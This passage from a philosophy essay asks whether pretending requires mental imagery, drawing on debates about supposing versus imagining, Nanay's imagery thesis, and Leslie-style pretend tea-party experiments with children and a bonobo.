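Kind disagrees about entertaining, or at least comes close to disagreeing. In *Book Symposium*, a commentary on Arcangeli's book, she describes teaching conditional proof in a logic class. Given that Draco laughs if Harry faints, and that Harry is ashamed if Draco laughs, the students have to show that Harry is ashamed if he faints. They suppose that he faints and see what follows. Kind says they only have to bring this content before their minds, which takes little effort and no image of Harry. Imagining that Harry faints takes something more, which she compares to the "peculiar effort of mind" that Descartes thought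 imagining required. On her view, this extra element has a feel, whereas supposing feels like nothing beyond having a thought.

Arcangeli replies that Kind has described entertaining a thought rather than supposing it. To suppose that Harry faints is to take it as if it were true, and this can be hard even when the thought itself is easy to have. Kind's own example supports Arcangeli's view that supposing involves more than Kind allows. A student who merely had the words "Harry faints" in mind would have no reason to conclude that Draco laughs; she can conclude it only by taking the fainting as given. This doesn't show that taking something as given has a feel of its own, so Kind may still be right that supposing and imagining feel different.

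Arcangeli proposes that supposing re-creates *acceptance*, a state similar to belief but with a different relation to evidence and truth. Philosophers often illustrate acceptance with a defence lawyer who takes her client's innocence as given in court, whatever she privately thinks. Arcangeli calls this sort "pragmatic". It is so similar to supposing that reducing one to the other would explain little. She proposes that supposing instead re-creates a "doxastic" acceptance, which is closer to belief. She argues that supposing has its freedom and fixedness because it re-creates this state, while cognitive imagining lacks them because it re-creates belief. On this view, supposing is a third kind of imagining, alongside the sensory and the cognitive.

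This depends on a fine distinction between belief and doxastic acceptance. A reader who doubts the distinction can instead adopt Currie and Ravenscroft's view that supposing is ordinary belief-like imagining that happens to stay isolated from desire-like imagining. Someone who supposes that Juliet dies works out what follows, but doesn't also wish, within the story, that Juliet would live.

On either classification, Kind can no longer answer an example of imageless imagining by calling it supposing, because supposing would be imagining too. But this wouldn't be enough to show that a person without images can pretend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan argue that imagining tends to move people to pretend, while supposing tends not to. A logic student who supposes that Harry faints does not act out a faint. If pretending requires the kind of imagining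 that moves people to act, then supposing without images may be irrelevant, and the question is still whether cognitive imagining requires images.

### Nanay's case against imagination

In *Against imagination*, Nanay proposes replacing the everyday notion of imagination with mental imagery, and compares this to how biologists classify plants. Everyday words such as "lily" and "beech tree" work well enough on a walk in the forest, but they don't match the groups that biologists use. Biologists replace them with better categories of about the same size, such as the genus *Erythronium*, rather than giving up everything larger than a cell. Similarly, people could go on using the word "imagination" in conversation, but it wouldn't be a basic part of a theory of the mind.

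Nanay's complaint about "imagining" is that it is an everyday word. Everyday words evolved to help people communicate, so there is no reason to expect them to pick out the mind's real parts. He does not object to the variety of imaginings, since mammals are varied too and "mammal" is a perfectly good category. He thinks mental imagery is a better category because scientists gave the term a technical meaning. His definition is the broad one that allows for unconscious imagery, and it covers flashbacks, tunes stuck in one's head, and the voices viewers seem to hear when they watch television with the sound off. He argues that since perception can be unconscious, it would be arbitrary to deny that imagery can be.

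If imagery is to take over the work of imagination, there had better not be any imagining that has nothing to do with imagery. Sensory imagining is no problem, since Nanay regards it as the voluntary use of conscious imagery. Cognitive imagining, which he calls "propositional", is the hard case. He won't settle it by introspection, because an image that a person isn't aware of could be there all the same. So he turns to experiments on language. The argument goes like this:

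1. Understanding or producing language triggers early perceptual representations without a matching stimulus.
2. Such representations are mental imagery, whether or not the person notices them.
3. Cognitive imagining relies on language.
4. So cognitive imagining involves mental imagery.

The second step follows from his definition. The first depends on experiments, and the third he states as an assumption.

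### Do words call up images?

Nanay cites, among other studies, Noorman, Neville and Simanova (2018), *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations*. Twenty Dutch speakers heard the name of a fruit or vegetable, saw a picture a second later, and pressed a button to say whether the two matched. The experimenters had chosen four fruits and four vegetables, pairing each fruit with a vegetable of roughly similar shape, such as a kiwi with a potato and a banana with a zucchini. Each person did 960 trials while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

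People were slower to reject a picture that had a similar shape to the object they had heard named. Someone who had heard "kiwi" took longer to reject a potato than a banana, even though a banana is also a fruit. Category made no difference to their speed. In the recordings, similarity of shape affected the response at the back of the head from 86 milliseconds after the picture appeared, while category had no reliable effect until about 450 milliseconds. An earlier experiment by Bastien Boutonnet and Gary Lupyan compared words with familiar noises, such as "dog" with a bark. Pictures produced an earlier and larger response, about 100 milliseconds after they appeared, when they followed a word than when they followed a noise.

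Nanay argues that language and vision must meet at a very early stage, because a hundred milliseconds is too short for a signal to travel up to the higher parts of the brain and back down to the visual cortex. But these experiments measure time from when the picture appears. Noorman and colleagues' participants had heard the word a full second earlier, which is plenty of time for a signal to make that trip and prepare the visual system for something potato-shaped. The result therefore doesn't show that words reach early vision within a tenth of a second, though it does suggest that some information about shape was active before the picture appeared, which is close to what Nanay needs.

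The participants also had good reason to prepare, because they knew a picture was coming, the word matched it on 30 percent of trials, and shape helped them decide. Noorman and colleagues point out that this made them likely to attend to shape. A person who hears "potato" while someone reads out a shopping list has no such task, and may or may not attend to shape.

Nanay also appeals to an older theory, Allan Paivio's dual coding. Psychologists found that people recall concrete words such as "homeowner" more easily than abstract ones such as "homology", even allowing for how common the words are. Paivio explains this by proposing that people store a concrete word together with an image, which gives them a second way to recall it. This is weak evidence that understanding a word requires an image, though it may well be how memory works. A biologist who has trouble recalling "homology" from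 a list still knows what it means, and images are vaguest for abstract words. Bergen and colleagues found interference for concrete sentences but not for abstract ones, which also suggests that understanding a word does not require an image.

More recent studies have not settled how far language depends on sensory representations. *The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search* (2024) reports no consensus on how much language affects perception, or how. *Spoken words affect visual object recognition* (2025) notes that the word "frog" and a croak can both help people spot a frog, but it is unclear whether they activate the same representations. If they don't, the word may convey something more abstract than what a frog looks like.

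The most direct test so far is in Chkhaidze's (2026) dissertation, *Individual Differences in the Format of Mental Representations and Their Cognitive Consequences*, which examines whether people with weaker imagery understand sentences differently. In the first experiment, 110 people read sentences such as "There was an owl in the sky", then saw a picture and said whether the sentence had mentioned the object. The right answer was yes whether the owl's wings were spread or folded, but people were faster and more accurate when the wings were spread, which fits the sentence better. Earlier studies found the same effect. If the advantage comes from picturing the owl, it should be larger in people with vivid imagery, but scores on the vividness questionnaire did not predict its size.

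Chkhaidze then recorded brain activity from 34 people who reported imagery ranging from none to extremely vivid. In those with strong imagery, a picture of the wrong shape produced a distinctive response over the back of the head between 150 and 190 milliseconds after it appeared, a period researchers associate with the visual processing of objects. This response was largely absent in those with weak imagery. But a later response, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, differed between right and wrong shapes regardless of how vivid people's imagery was. Chkhaidze suggests that people can form the same expectation in different ways. A reader who learns that there was a duck in the pond might picture it swimming, or might go from *duck* to *pond* to *water* to *swimming* without picturing anything.

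The second experiment was small, and this time people were no faster or more accurate with matching pictures. The recordings also began with the picture, so they can't show what happened while people read the sentence. Still, the result is hard for Nanay to explain. The difference appeared in the brain response, so he can't attribute it to what people notice about themselves, and unconscious imagery should have produced the early response in weak imagers too. The result also raises a doubt about the older studies. Noorman and colleagues averaged over all their participants, so their effect could have come mainly from the people who picture things vividly.

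The evidence supports a weaker version of Nanay's first step. Concrete words often prepare people to see what the words describe, especially when a picture is about to appear. But Nanay's argument requires language to trigger imagery every time, and the experiments don't show that.

### From language to imagining

Even if cognitive imagining always comes with imagery, that imagery may not be part of the imagining. Nanay's example is imagining that Paris is the capital of Italy, and he suggests that the accompanying imagery might be the taste of good coffee in a Parisian café. He grants that such imagery needn't fix what the person is imagining, but then it is hard to see why it should count as part of the imagining. The taste of coffee doesn't capture a capital city in Kind's sense, and it may merely accompany the imagining, like Titchener's scoop.

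The third step, that cognitive imagining relies on language, is also doubtful. Someone who reads the instruction to imagine that Paris is the capital of Italy processes a sentence, but a child who pushes a wooden block across the carpet and takes it to be a train may not. Adults may also have thoughts with a sentence-like structure that are not in English or Dutch, and experiments on spoken Dutch don't test those. The assumption also fits oddly with the rest of Nanay's essay, where he compares language to the icing on a cake and urges philosophers to begin with the capacities that people share with other animals. Anyone who takes this advice should hesitate to assume that imagining that something is so depends on words. Nanay could reply that any wordless imagining must be made of images, but that is the point in dispute.

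A further difficulty is that the argument applies to much more than imagining. Nanay introduces it with a remark by the philosopher David Kaplan that many beliefs have the form "The color of her hair is ___", with an image in the blank. If language always triggers imagery, then believing, doubting and reading all involve imagery as much as imagining does. Nanay accepts this, and says that supposing involves imagery for the same reasons. He has revived Aristotle's view that the soul never thinks without an image, but he allows that the image may be unconscious.

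This changes the argument that people without imagery cannot pretend. Its first premise, that imagining needs imagery, would be true of everyone who imagines in words. But anyone who can read a timetable would also count as having imagery, so it would be very hard to find a language speaker who lacks it. The argument would therefore not show that people who report no images are unable to imagine or pretend. Whether they have unconscious imagery is a separate question that only experiments on them can settle.

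### Is imagining a supposition with images added?

Imagery accompanies supposing as well as imagining, so Nanay can't use its mere presence to tell them apart. He distinguishes them by what a person does next. Someone who supposes that *a* = *b* is done once she has grasped it, while someone who imagines that Paris is the capital of Italy goes on to fill in what she imagines, which Nanay calls elaboration. Filling it in with further propositions wouldn't distinguish imagining from supposing, because a mathematician does that too when she derives a contradiction from a supposition. Nanay concludes that the elaboration must use imagery. On his view, cognitive imagining is a supposition that a person elaborates with images, conscious or unconscious. This makes it a hybrid of supposing and sensory imagining, and hardly a separate kind of state.

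On this account, imagery is part of imagining but only accompanies supposing. The experiments on language don't support this claim, because they can't distinguish imagery that is part of a state from imagery that accompanies it. The claim rests entirely on the argument that only imagery could do the elaborating.

Arcangeli rejects that argument. She thinks the difference lies in what people do with a content, whatever its format. Someone who supposes that Paris is the capital of Italy has to keep to the logical consequences, such as that Rome is no longer the capital. Someone who imagines it can explore freely. She might put the Colosseum near the Eiffel Tower, or decide that the Romans resent the change, even though this doesn't follow from Paris being the capital. Both could think entirely in propositions, and one would still be supposing and the other imagining. This seems right, and it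 removes Nanay's reason for bringing in images.

Nanay responds by appealing to feeling. Writing the day before the 2024 American presidential election, he reports that he could suppose for the sake of argument that the Republican candidate would win without much distress, but that imagining it was painful and exhausting. He attributes the difference to "emotionally laden mental imagery", and suggests that he and Arcangeli may both be right. Supposing would add a *treat this as true* flag, and imagining would add the images.

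The example shows that imagining can hurt more than supposing, but not that the images cause the hurt. A person might dread the result because she has worked out what it would mean for her sister's visa, which she could do without picturing a victory speech or anything else.

Nanay also thinks that imagery explains why people resist imagining some things that they can easily suppose. In the standard example, the philosopher Kendall Walton asks readers to imagine that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. People can suppose this, but many can't imagine it. Nanay's explanation is that the elaboration fails. But a mental image of the killing would look the same whether the killing was right or wrong, and nobody has difficulty imagining that it was wrong. So the image can't be what stops people from imagining that it was right. A horrifying image might stop them,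 but then the horror would explain their resistance, and a reader can be horrified by Giselda without picturing her.

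## What role does imagery play in theories that give imagining its own mental attitude?

Even if people can imagine some things without images, they might need images to pretend, because pretending might depend on the kind of imagining that uses them. If it does, that should show up in theories that treat imagining as a basic attitude, alongside belief and desire, and explain how it leads people to act. Much of the modern debate about these theories goes back to Alan Leslie's work with two-year-olds.

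### Which cup is empty?

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich quote Leslie's account of his tea-party experiment. A child pretends to fill two toy cups with juice or tea from a bottle. The experimenter tells her to watch, turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back beside the other. He then asks her to point to the full cup and to the empty one. Both cups were actually empty throughout, but two-year-olds pointed to the one he had turned over as the empty cup.

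The child can't get the answer by looking, since both cups are empty. She has to remember that both contain tea in the game, and use her ordinary knowledge of liquids to work out what happens to the tea when someone turns a cup over, even though she knows the tea isn't there. Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, describe a similar task in which the experimenter pretends to fill two cups with water and "drinks" from one. A child who then wants a "drink" has to choose the other cup. Children can follow pretense in tasks like these by age two, and in very simple ones at 15 or 16 months.

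Neither task reveals whether the child pictures the tea splashing out, since she would point to the same cup either way.

Some inferences that adults make in pretense are even harder to explain by mental imagery. Nichols and Stich had ten college students act out scenes such as baking a cake, being a dead cat and eating in a restaurant. In one fast-food scene, the cashier charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and handed back $15.15. The student had to subtract to work out the change, and picturing the food would not have helped with that.

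### The possible world box

Nichols and Stich's 2000 model starts from the common view that the mind contains beliefs and desires, which they draw as two boxes. Putting states in the same box means only that they have similar causes and effects, not that they share a place in the brain. They add a "possible world box", which holds representations of what the world would be like given some assumption, whether or not the person believes the assumption or wants it to be true.

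In Leslie's experiment, the process begins when the *pretense premise*, "We are going to have a tea party", goes into the possible world box. Very little follows from this premise alone, so the child's beliefs go in too, including what she knows about tea and cups. A mechanism called the UpDater removes or changes any that contradict the game, such as the belief that both cups are dry. People need such a mechanism outside pretense too, because they are always learning things that conflict with their existing beliefs. When Nichols hears a teddy bear hit the floor of his baby's room, followed by giggling, he stops believing that she is asleep but still believes that she has a crib. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the mind does this so quickly.

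When the experimenter turns over the green cup, for example, the child adds that fact to the other premises of the pretense, and her ordinary reasoning produces "The green cup is empty." She already believed this, because the cup really was empty. The belief and the pretense have the same content, and on this model they differ only in function. Keeping the pretense in a separate box also explains why she doesn't leave the laboratory believing that the other cup is full of tea.

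Reasoning can't supply everything that happens in a game of pretend. A child who knows the usual "script" for a tea party can tell that pouring comes before drinking, but not whether the tea is too hot or who gets the first cup. Nichols and Stich propose a "Script Elaborator" that fills in such details, and the students in their study invented them freely. When a pretend diner wanted a sharper knife for his lamb chops, the student playing the waiter brought him a two-handed Japanese sword and later accidentally beheaded the diner's imaginary companion with it, though he told the researchers afterwards that he would never be so careless with a sword in real life.

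To explain why the child acts out the tea party she imagines, Nichols and Stich say she also has an ordinary belief and an ordinary desire. She has the conditional belief that if this were a tea party and someone had tipped out the green cup, the green cup would be empty. She wants to behave more or less as she would if the premise were true. The "more or less" matters because pretenders usually don't carry out the full action. One student, pretending that there was a burglar in the basement, picked up a real telephone and touched the buttons for 9-1-1 without pressing them.

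Images have almost no part in Nichols and Stich's account of pretense. In discussing the dead cat, they mention representations of what the cat looks like, which could be images or something more like a description. One student held her arms up stiffly to suggest rigor mortis, but she could have done this simply from knowing that corpses stiffen. Nichols and Stich suggest that the contents of the possible world box are in the same "code" as beliefs, and they don't insist that this code resembles language. Their model therefore allows for images without requiring them. If a child can believe that a cup is empty without an image, she can also pretend that it is empty without one.

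### Leslie's concept of pretending

Leslie agrees that the mind must keep what a child pretends apart from what she believes. Otherwise a child who treated a banana as a telephone might conclude that some bananas are telephones. He calls this separation "decoupling", and Nichols and Stich regard their possible world box as another way of describing it. But they reject his further claim that children have an innate concept, PRETEND, and use it whenever they pretend. On his account, a girl who sees her mother talking into a banana uses this concept to think that her mother is pretending the banana is a telephone. To join in, she thinks the same of herself, and this thought helps direct what she does.

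The main argument for the concept is that children can follow other people's pretense as early as they can pretend themselves. As Friedman and Leslie point out, being able to do something doesn't usually mean being able to recognize it in others. An infant can remember things without knowing that other people remember. If children use a single concept both to pretend and to recognize pretense, we would expect the two abilities to appear together.

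Nichols and Stich reply that the girl can join in without knowing anything about her mother's mind. She only has to notice that her mother is doing what would make sense if the banana were a telephone. They also compare pretending to wanting. A baby can want milk without having the concept of wanting, and they likewise see no reason to think a child needs the concept of pretending in order to pretend.

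Friedman and Leslie object that a child who understood pretense only as behaviour would see it where there was none. A mother who answers a real telephone is also doing what would make sense if it were a telephone. The child might avoid this mistake by noticing that a banana isn't a telephone, but she would still have trouble telling whether a mother talking into a banana was pretending or confused. This seems to be a weakness in Nichols and Stich's account of how children recognize pretense. It is less of a problem for their account of how children pretend, which doesn't depend on their account of recognition.

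Neither side relies on mental images. An image of tea in a cup would need decoupling as much as a sentence would, since the image doesn't show whether the tea is real. If Leslie is right, pretenders need a particular concept, which a person could presumably have without picturing anything.

### A juice party for a bonobo

Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tried a version of Leslie's test on an ape. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, they report three experiments with Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with symbols called lexigrams and was known for understanding spoken English. According to Scientific American, Bastos modelled the study on 1980s research in which children took part in pretend tea parties.

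*Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes how Kanzi, then 43, was tested. He first watched someone pour real juice into one of two cups, and he pointed to the right cup in all 18 trials. In the test, the experimenter "poured" from an empty pitcher into two empty cups, "emptied" one of them back into the pitcher and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi got no reward for a correct answer. He pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time.

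He might have thought the cup held real juice. To check this, the experimenters offered him a cup of real juice and a cup they had only pretended to fill, and he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. A third experiment repeated the first with pretend grapes in two jars, and he found the remaining grape in 31 of 45 trials.

Kanzi was wrong about a third of the time in the pretend trials. He may have been bored, since nothing depended on his answers, or he may have found the game difficult. PBS's *Can apes play pretend?* reports that not all scientists are convinced by the study. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* treats the results as evidence of pretend play, but following a game is different from playing one, and Kanzi only had to point. The experimenters did the pouring, and he didn't have to drink from the cup as if it held juice.

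Bastos and Krupenye conclude that Kanzi could form "secondary representations", which are cut off from the here and now. This is close to Leslie's idea of decoupling. On Leslie's account, Kanzi also needed the concept PRETEND to follow the game, whereas on Nichols and Stich's account he only needed to understand that the experimenter was behaving as if there were juice.

The study's abstract does not mention mental imagery, and pointing could not have shown whether Kanzi or Leslie's two-year-olds had any. Kanzi is also not a good test of Nanay's assumption that cognitive imagining relies on language, because he had spent decades around English speakers. Bastos and Krupenye conclude that at least an ape raised among humans can form secondary representations, and that the capacity probably dates back 6 to 9 million years, to the common ancestors of humans and bonobos.

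### Does imagining have to continue while a person pretends?

On Nichols and Stich's model, pretense usually starts with imagining, but a belief and a desire produce the movements, so a person can stop imagining before she acts. In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, Van Leeuwen points out that because imagining affects behaviour only through conditional beliefs, a pretender who already had those beliefs would move in exactly the same way if she imagined nothing.

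Elizabeth Picciuto and Peter Carruthers tied pretending more closely to imagining in a 2016 chapter for a handbook edited by Kind. They held that a person pretends only while imagining guides what she does. Their view fits the fact that pretending usually requires ignoring the obvious response to one's surroundings. A child pretending that a banana is a phone, for example, needs something to keep her talking into it instead of peeling it. Their view also suggests that a father who keeps going through the motions of a pretend tea party while thinking about tomorrow's meeting is no longer pretending, unless he is still imagining enough to guide his actions.

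Picciuto and Carruthers draw the strictest link between imagining and pretending, but they count supposing as imagining, which makes their condition much easier to meet. The father only has to keep supposing that there is tea in the cup. Kind says that supposing requires no image, so even she could accept that a person might meet this condition without one.

Doggett and Egan argue that supposing doesn't move people to act. A logic student who supposes that Harry faints stays in her chair. But she also has no wish to act out a faint. If the motive for pretending comes from a separate desire, as Nichols and Stich think, a supposition could guide her once she had that desire. In a 2023 paper with Heather Adair, Carruthers gave up his earlier view that pretending requires imagining.

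### Images that guide movement

Van Leeuwen argues that imagining guides action directly, partly because he thinks conditional beliefs can't explain pretending. In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, he describes two improvisers in a pretend duel who suddenly pretended to mount pterodactyls and joust. Surely neither believed he would do this in a duel. A person pretending to be a doctor can also choose whether to perform an operation or refuse to, but she doesn't seem to choose what to believe about herself.

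Nichols and Stich can reply to both examples. The conditional beliefs in their theory can be about what *might* happen as well as what would, so the pretend doctor can believe both that she might operate and that she might refuse. The duellists can add pterodactyls to the premise before working out what to do with them.

A harder case for explaining pretense through conditional beliefs comes from *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which James Dean plays a teenager who pretends to be a married man looking at a house. Imagining that he was both a teenager and a married adult wouldn't help Dean play the part. But he could believe that if he were this teenager, he might act like a husband. Van Leeuwen has shown that such conditional beliefs must sometimes be complicated, but not that people can't have them.

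His story about a skunk shows his own theory most clearly. While jogging, he saw a skunk ahead of him. He visualized it spraying, imagined running across the street beyond the reach of the spray, and then took that route. The imagined spray appeared to him *in* the street he was looking at, so he could tell how far to run. He used this image to construct what movement scientists call a forward model, a representation of a movement that anticipates how the body will move if the person carries it out.

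He thinks most of this would have happened in the same way if he had only pretended that there was a skunk. An image would have replaced the sight of the skunk. He would have known that the skunk was imaginary and would not have expected to trip over it. Similarly, a child in a make-believe fight ducks a sword that she visualizes in her opponent's empty hand.

An image can also give a pretender something to copy. Someone playing charades draws a card that reads "flying bird", pictures a bird beating its wings, and flaps her arms to match. Van Leeuwen thinks this works much like copying a bird she can see.

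The neuroscience Van Leeuwen cites supports part of the theory. For example, O'Craven and Kanwisher found that a brain area that responds to faces is active both when people see faces and when they imagine them. This makes it plausible that mental images can serve some of the functions of perception. Van Leeuwen also cites Perky's participants, who mistook faint pictures on a screen for their own mental images, as evidence that images can blend into what people see. But he acknowledges that, as far as he knew, nobody had rigorously tested whether this blending happens during pretend play. Active play, such as a pretend sword fight, is hard to study in a brain scanner because participants have to lie down.

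### Could someone pretend without these images?

Van Leeuwen's main thesis is that there is a form of imagining in which an image guides a person's movements and the person takes the right attitude toward what it shows. This combination is enough to produce pretense, but it is only one way pretense can come about. The attitude is necessary here because an image also guides someone who walks around an armchair in the dark, and that person isn't pretending. Other pretenders may not need an image, as one of Van Leeuwen's own examples suggests. A guest at a grand lunch might imagine that he is an actor in a Gilbert and Sullivan musical without visualizing anything beyond the people and plates in front of him.

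Parts of *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* sound more general. Van Leeuwen claims that the imaginings most directly responsible for pretense are "spatially rich", and he argues that imagining *that* something is so can't explain how varied and complex pretense is. A child who imagines only that there is a sword nearby won't know which way to duck. But he counts both representations of bodily movement and images that resemble perception as spatially rich, so even the general claim doesn't require a pretender to visualize the sword.

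The argument also works better for invisible swords than for tea parties, where props do much of what the image does for the child with the invisible sword. A girl with a plastic pot can see the pot and the cup, so she can see where to tilt the pot. She still has to imagine that there is tea in it, but this makes little difference to where she puts her hand.

Images matter most in what Van Leeuwen calls semi-pretense. In one example, Jennifer and Leroy are watching children jump off a high diving board. After a graceful dive, they shout "Ten!" and each hold up ten fingers. Their behaviour falls somewhere between pretending to be judges and simply giving their opinions. Van Leeuwen defines such behaviour as action influenced by an image that the person copies without intending to pretend. By this definition, nobody could semi-pretend without an image. But Jennifer could hold up ten fingers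 without forming an image, because she knows that judges give marks out of ten, and her behaviour would be just as hard to classify. The definition therefore treats one possible cause of semi-pretense as a requirement for it.

In *Imagination and Action*, Van Leeuwen argues that an image can determine what a person is doing. Someone who says "about this big" and holds her hands apart may be showing the size of a groundhog or of a porcupine. If she doesn't know the animal's name, the image in her mind may be the only thing that determines which. The same could be true of someone who strokes an invisible animal. If she does know the name, however, the thought "this is a groundhog" could determine which animal it is without an image.

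In the same chapter, he describes a case of pretending without mentioning images. A man imagines that a ruler is a sword, that a pillow is a monster and that a thrust will kill it. He wants to kill the monster, so he thrusts the ruler into the pillow. He also needs ordinary beliefs about the ruler and the pillow to hit one with the other. Children likewise keep track of both the pretense and the real objects. Golomb and Kuersten (1996) had adults make playdough "cookies" with children and then take a real bite out of one. The children were typically surprised, which suggests that they had known all along that it was playdough.

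It is odd to say that the man wants to kill a monster, since he knows that there isn't one. Doggett and Egan, like Currie and Ravenscroft, say that he has a desire-like imagining, which is related to desire as cognitive imagining is to belief. Van Leeuwen and Kind think no such state is needed. Van Leeuwen's counterexample is someone who pretends to eat Limburger cheese while the thought of it disgusts him. He would need an imaginary desire to eat it, to explain his chewing, and another never to eat it, to explain his disgust. Whoever is right, the dispute has little effect on whether pretending requires images. A person can want it to rain tomorrow without picturing rain, and a state modelled on wanting should be no different, so pretenders could have desire-like imaginings in any format.

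There is also some doubt about whether imagining can motivate action without help from belief. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that all recent theories on which imagining motivates action still face the objection that intervening beliefs are what actually motivate it. If so, Van Leeuwen's images may shape how a pretender moves without motivating her to move. That would still be a substantial role, but it makes it easier to see how someone might pretend without imagery.

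### Who holds both halves of the argument?

A philosopher who denies that people can pretend without mental images has to hold both that pretending requires imagining and that imagining requires images. The first claim is popular. According to *Pretending as Imaginative Rehearsal* (2015), theorists agree that pretending involves generating imaginary scenarios, reasoning from them and deliberately acting on them. Most philosophers reject the second claim, and the only exception Kind cites is her own 2001 paper.

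Nichols and Stich treat imagining as essential to pretense but do not specify whether it takes the form of imagery. Picciuto and Carruthers require imagining throughout but accept supposing as sufficient. Van Leeuwen gives images the largest role, though he also allows for imagining without them, as in his example of the immortal elves.

David Velleman comes closer to joining the two claims. He describes a child who pretends to be an elephant by imagining weighing a ton, walking on stumpy legs and carrying floppy ears, and then waiting to see what she feels inclined to do, rather than by working out how elephants behave and copying them. This sounds like sensory imagining, since a heavy body and floppy ears would have a feel. But Velleman explains her actions by saying that imagining takes the place of belief and works together with her wishes, and that explanation doesn't depend on whether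 she imagines in images or in some other format.

Kind holds that imagining needs images, but she need not hold that pretending does. In *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, she describes two brothers who fight with tree branches, each pretending that his branch is a light saber, and reports that philosophers explain such games by what the boys imagine. Since she thinks philosophers use "imagining" for more than one mental activity, she can say that the boys are doing something philosophers call imagining but that needs no images. If she said instead that pretending requires imagining in her own sense, she would have to deny that a boy who swings his branch, shouts and dodges is pretending if he has no mental images.

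## Can ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions explain pretending?

A boy who fights his brother with a tree branch knows that it is a branch. He also knows roughly how people in films fight with light sabers, and he wants to fight like that. Langland-Hassan thinks these ordinary beliefs and desires, along with an intention to act on them, are enough for the boy to be pretending, whether or not he pictures a glowing blade.

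In *Summary of Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan explains that the method of his 2020 book was to do without imagination for as long as possible and see what he couldn't explain. He tried this with pretending, reasoning about what might have happened, enjoying fiction and being creative, and never found that he needed imagination. He concludes that imagining consists of beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, not that it doesn't exist. This is a deflationary account of imagining. Rival *sui generis* accounts treat imagining as a basic attitude of its own.

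On Langland-Hassan's view, a child who imagines that a lump of mud is a pie believes that it is a pie *in the game*, which explains why she praises it but doesn't eat it. She doesn't believe, even weakly, that it is really a pie. The view also allows different imaginings to consist of different mental states. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (Alon Chasid, 2025), which criticizes the theory, illustrates this with someone who imagines that Bernie Sanders is president. Her imagining may be a judgment about a novel if she is reading one in which he is president, or it may be a wish in another setting.

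### What makes an act pretense

The first part of Langland-Hassan's two-part definition says that someone takes part in a *pretense episode* when, and only when, she intentionally makes one thing like another while believing that the first thing isn't the other and won't become it as a result. A woman who limps and growls to make herself like a pirate is pretending, provided she knows that she isn't a pirate and that limping won't make her one. Someone who throws a pencil across the room, tip first, to make it like a rocket is also pretending. Neither needs an audience, so the definition can include a child who plays at being a superhero alone in the backyard. J. L. Austin's 1958 proposal, that a pretender tries to give other people a false impression, leaves that child out.

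The definition doesn't mention imagining. Picciuto and Carruthers think it has to, and give the example of a girl who sets out on Halloween pretending to be a witch, but after a while is just chatting with her friends in a pointed hat. They say she has stopped pretending because she has stopped imagining that she is a witch. Langland-Hassan agrees that she has stopped pretending, but thinks this is because she is no longer trying to be like a witch. When she starts cackling again at the next front door, she can rely on what she knew about witches before she put the costume on, such as that they cackle, ride brooms and stir cauldrons.

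A man who stubs his toe on a bar stool may hobble around swearing, much like a pirate with a peg leg, but he isn't pretending to be one. He isn't imagining that he is a pirate, but he also doesn't intend to act like one, and the missing intention is enough to explain why he isn't pretending.

People can also pretend things that they believe, which seems to contradict the definition. Suppose that a philosophy professor playing charades draws a card that reads "philosophy professor". He rubs his chin and nods as if he had just heard something profound. He is pretending to be a professor, and he knows that he is one. Langland-Hassan points out that he is also acting like someone who is having deep thoughts, which he doesn't believe he is having, and this starts a pretense episode. Under the second part of the definition, a person pretends *that* something is so when she intentionally makes it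 seem so as part of such an episode. The child in Leslie's tea-party experiment therefore pretends that the empty cup is empty, since pointing to it is part of acting like someone at a tea party. If she stops to look at an itchy cut on her finger, that isn't part of the episode, because she isn't doing it for the sake of the game.

According to Langland-Hassan, nobody can pretend *only* things that she believes. If a woman waves her hand and says she is pretending only that she has a hand, what she says is false. She could pretend that her hand is on fire, and she would then also be pretending that she has a hand. This seems right, and it makes the professor's case much less of a problem.

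Copying is harder to separate from pretending. Someone who admires how Gottfried knots his tie may copy the knot, a Full Windsor. He isn't pretending, because he expects to end up with a real Full Windsor. Van Leeuwen suggested a more difficult case to Langland-Hassan, in which he wants a croquet wicket and bends a wire to make it like a horseshoe. He knows the wire won't become a horseshoe, so he seems to meet the definition of pretending, but he isn't pretending. Langland-Hassan replies that Van Leeuwen intends only to make the wire horseshoe-shaped, which it will be. He wouldn't be satisfied if it were merely as stiff as a horseshoe. The girl on Halloween, by contrast, wants to be like a witch in any noticeable way she can manage.

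This reply works for the wire but not for every similar case. A cook who makes a vegetarian burger may want it to be like beef in every way she can manage. She knows it isn't beef and won't become beef, but she isn't pretending that it is. She *would* be pretending if she served it to her brother as beef. The definition therefore seems too broad and seems to give too little weight to the purpose of the act. Langland-Hassan says people mostly pretend to play, deceive or entertain, and he could build these purposes into the definition without mentioning imagining. Mental images would not help to distinguish pretending from other acts, since the man bending the wire may well be picturing a horseshoe.

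### What the child at the tea party has to think

A definition of pretending doesn't explain how people do it. Langland-Hassan begins with an easy case, a five-year-old called Sally who crawls about, roars and swipes at the air. Most theorists would say that she thinks "I am a lion", and that her mind has to keep this thought separate from her belief that she is a girl. Langland-Hassan denies that she needs the thought. On his account, she remembers that lions walk on four legs and roar, and decides to do the same. She wants to act like a lion, not to work out what would happen if she were one. If she shouts "I'm a lion!", she may just be telling the others what she is doing.

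Leslie's tea party is harder to explain, because the child has to keep track of tea that isn't there. Langland-Hassan goes through what she has to think:

1. The experimenter sets out the cups with knowing looks and exaggerated movements. The child realizes that this is a game of acting like people at a tea party, and she wants to play.
2. He tilts the bottle over both cups. She works out that if he had poured tea into them, both would now be full, so she should act as if they were.
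3. He turns the green cup upside down. She knows that liquid spills out of an overturned cup and stays in one that nobody moves.
4. She concludes that if there had been tea in both cups, the green one would now be empty and the other one still full.
5. He asks her which cup is empty. She still wants to play, so she points to the green one.

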